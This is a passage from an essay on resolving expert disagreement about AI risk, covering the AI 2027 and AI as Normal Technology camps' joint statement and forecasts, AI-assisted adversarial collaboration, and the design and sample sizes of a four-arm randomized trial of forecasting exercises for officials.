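A broader attempt brought together the *AI 2027* team with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. They published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk that November.

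In it, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if "strong AGI" is in use within a decade. Both camps define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* camp named no equivalent result that would show their own view to be wrong. Three of them gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, so each year without it would count against their view only a little.

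Most of the predictions the two camps shared could not show which camp was right. Both thought AI might soon outscore experts on most existing tests but might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. They also expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results of 2026 have put that in doubt, at least if mathematics counts as science. If this shared picture of 2029 proves wrong, that would count more against the other camp, because the *AI 2027* camp had agreed with it "only barely".

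The *AI 2027* team has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. After METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Because they had published their model's forecasts, readers could see how wrong it had been.

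In September 2026, before METR's report, Narayanan argued that even automating every task in most office jobs would not cause a sudden break, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He had predicted this for some time, so it is not an after-the-fact excuse, but few early results could count against his view. The clearest would be a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people, though he doubts that even this would necessarily lead to superintelligence. He does think people could lose control at that point, so a question about such a loop might matter to both camps.

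In their joint statement, the two camps promised measures that would show early on which future was arriving, but they do not appear to have published any. Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped start CRUX, a group of 17 researchers who have differing expectations and test AI on long, messy tasks. None of them is an *AI 2027* author. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes the first test, in which an AI agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's store for about $1,000. The agent made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. A test like this would suit a forecasting exercise if people on both sides first wrote down what they would conclude from each outcome.

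Other pairs do disagree about the near term. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an *AI 2027* author, sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, puts the chance at about 20%. If the explosion happens by then, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo's view by a factor of at least 2.5, and if not, it will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6. They also disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, which no result before 2029 is sure to settle.

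### Using AI to organise the disagreement

Finding good questions takes a lot of work, and AI may be able to do some of it. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to help settle a dispute about how people perceive minority faces. People tend to overestimate the share of such faces in a display, and the two camps disagreed about whether they do so more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. The models extracted each camp's claims, organised them and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts, ran two experiments and found that people do overestimate more in that case. After the camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

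Mellers and colleagues did not compare this with a collaboration that had no AI, so the data alone may explain the result. An experiment could also resolve their dispute quickly.

For AI risk, a model could read each side's writings, list conflicting claims, draft rules for resolving the forecasting questions, and look for cases the rules don't cover. Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI tool can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. This is less likely to work when the dispute is about AI and the tool comes from a company with a stake in the answer.

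In a trial, every group that forecasts should have the same AI assistant, or none, because an assistant can affect accuracy. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-augmented predictions* that AI assistants made human forecasters more accurate. But Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* that teams checking whether social science results could be reproduced did no better with AI help than without it.

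### A trial with four arms

Organisers need a comparison to tell whether the exercise changes anyone's judgment. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* explains that people who seek out good counterarguments differ from people who do not, so organisers can't just compare volunteers with everyone else. A trial would instead randomly assign people to one of four arms.

| Arm | What people do |
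|---|---|
| Forecasting alone | Every step except the exchange of reasons |
| Forecasting with opponents | Every step |
| Briefing | Read a short summary of expert forecasts and the main reasons for them |
| No exercise | Answer the surveys only |

Comparing the first arm with the last shows the effect of forecasting alone, and comparing the first two shows the effect of adding opponents. The briefing arm tests whether officials could skip the exercise and just read the forecasts.

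*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* provides a precedent for the logistics. It randomly assigned 900 people to four kinds of debate and matched each person with a human or AI opponent. AI opponents would make recruitment easier, but the trial would then test arguments written by AI, which some skeptics would dismiss for that reason.

The main outcome should be each person's risk estimate in log-odds:

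Log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is a change of 2.3, while a fall from 25% to 20% is a change of only 0.29. In percentage points, the fall is more than five times as large as the rise. The choice of scale affects how we judge the 2023 project, where the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Log-odds can also exaggerate tiny changes, since a move from one in a billion to one in a hundred million counts about as much as a move from 0.1% to 1%. Researchers should therefore also report how many people crossed a threshold that matters for policy, such as 2%.

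The other outcomes are certainty, measured by the width of each person's range, and support for one specific policy with a stated cost. Researchers should measure all of them before the exercise, just after it and six months later.

The most important follow-up comes when the questions resolve. Participants in all four arms should receive the same short summary of the results and then give a new risk estimate, which would show whether people who had made forecasts respond more than people who had not. Organisers could also ask only a random half of the forecasters to record their commitments in advance, to test whether commitments make people more willing to revise their estimates, which nobody yet knows.

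### How many people it would take

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To compare the averages of two arms, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The table uses the unrounded 15.7 instead of 16. Its last column assumes a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, which is only a guess.

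| Effect (d) | People per arm | What it would do to an estimate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 390 | Raise it to 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 63 | Raise it to 2.7% |
| 1.2 | 11 | Raise it to 10% |

The 2023 project had 11 people on each side. A trial with groups that small could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations, roughly enough to multiply a typical person's estimate of AI risk by ten. Even if the trial detected no effect, the exercise might have doubled people's estimates.

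The trial would need fewer people if researchers adjusted for each person's starting estimate of AI risk, because these estimates tend to change little. If estimates before and after the exercise have a correlation of 0.8, the 390 falls to about 140. Poor attendance would raise the number needed. Only 38% of the invited Brazilian mayors came to the session on tax letters. If officials attended at that rate, an effect of 0.5 among those who came would shrink to 0.19 across everyone invited, and the trial would need about 440 people per arm instead of 63.

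Averages can also hide convergence. In a trial with equal numbers of skeptics and worried people, the average does not move if skeptics raise their estimates and worried people lower theirs by the same amount. Such a trial needs about four times as many people to test whether the gap between the groups narrows as it does to test for an average shift of the same size.

### Finding the officials

A four-arm trial would need 252 people at 63 per arm, or 1,560 at 390 per arm. Friedman surveyed 1,894 officers and officials through four defence colleges, so even the larger number is possible for a short survey. Time is the harder constraint. If the exercise took ten hours, the two forecasting arms of the larger trial would use 7,800 hours of officials' time, and the median skeptic in 2023 put in 80 hours. A sensible first trial would be short, recruit through training courses that officials already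 attend, and aim to detect a moderate effect.

Participants recruited through such courses would mostly be mid-career staff. Their views matter because they write the briefs that ministers read, but they have seldom defended a position on AI in public and will not take the blame for a decision. They may therefore change their minds more easily than the people they work for. Researchers should also check later what participants wrote or recommended, as Hjort and colleagues did when they phoned the town halls, because estimates alone would not show whether the exercise changed what participants did.

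Well-known skeptics are scarcer than officials, so there may not be 63 willing to join each arm. Those who volunteer will probably be the most open to argument. The study team could instead recruit less prominent AI researchers who give catastrophe a very low probability, but they would have less of a public reputation to protect.

Officials who do the exercise may also repeat its arguments to colleagues in the arm with no exercise. Assigning whole offices to the same arm would prevent this, but the trial would have to be larger because people who work together tend to think alike. With ten people per office and a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' answers, it would need nearly twice as many people as a trial that assigned them individually.
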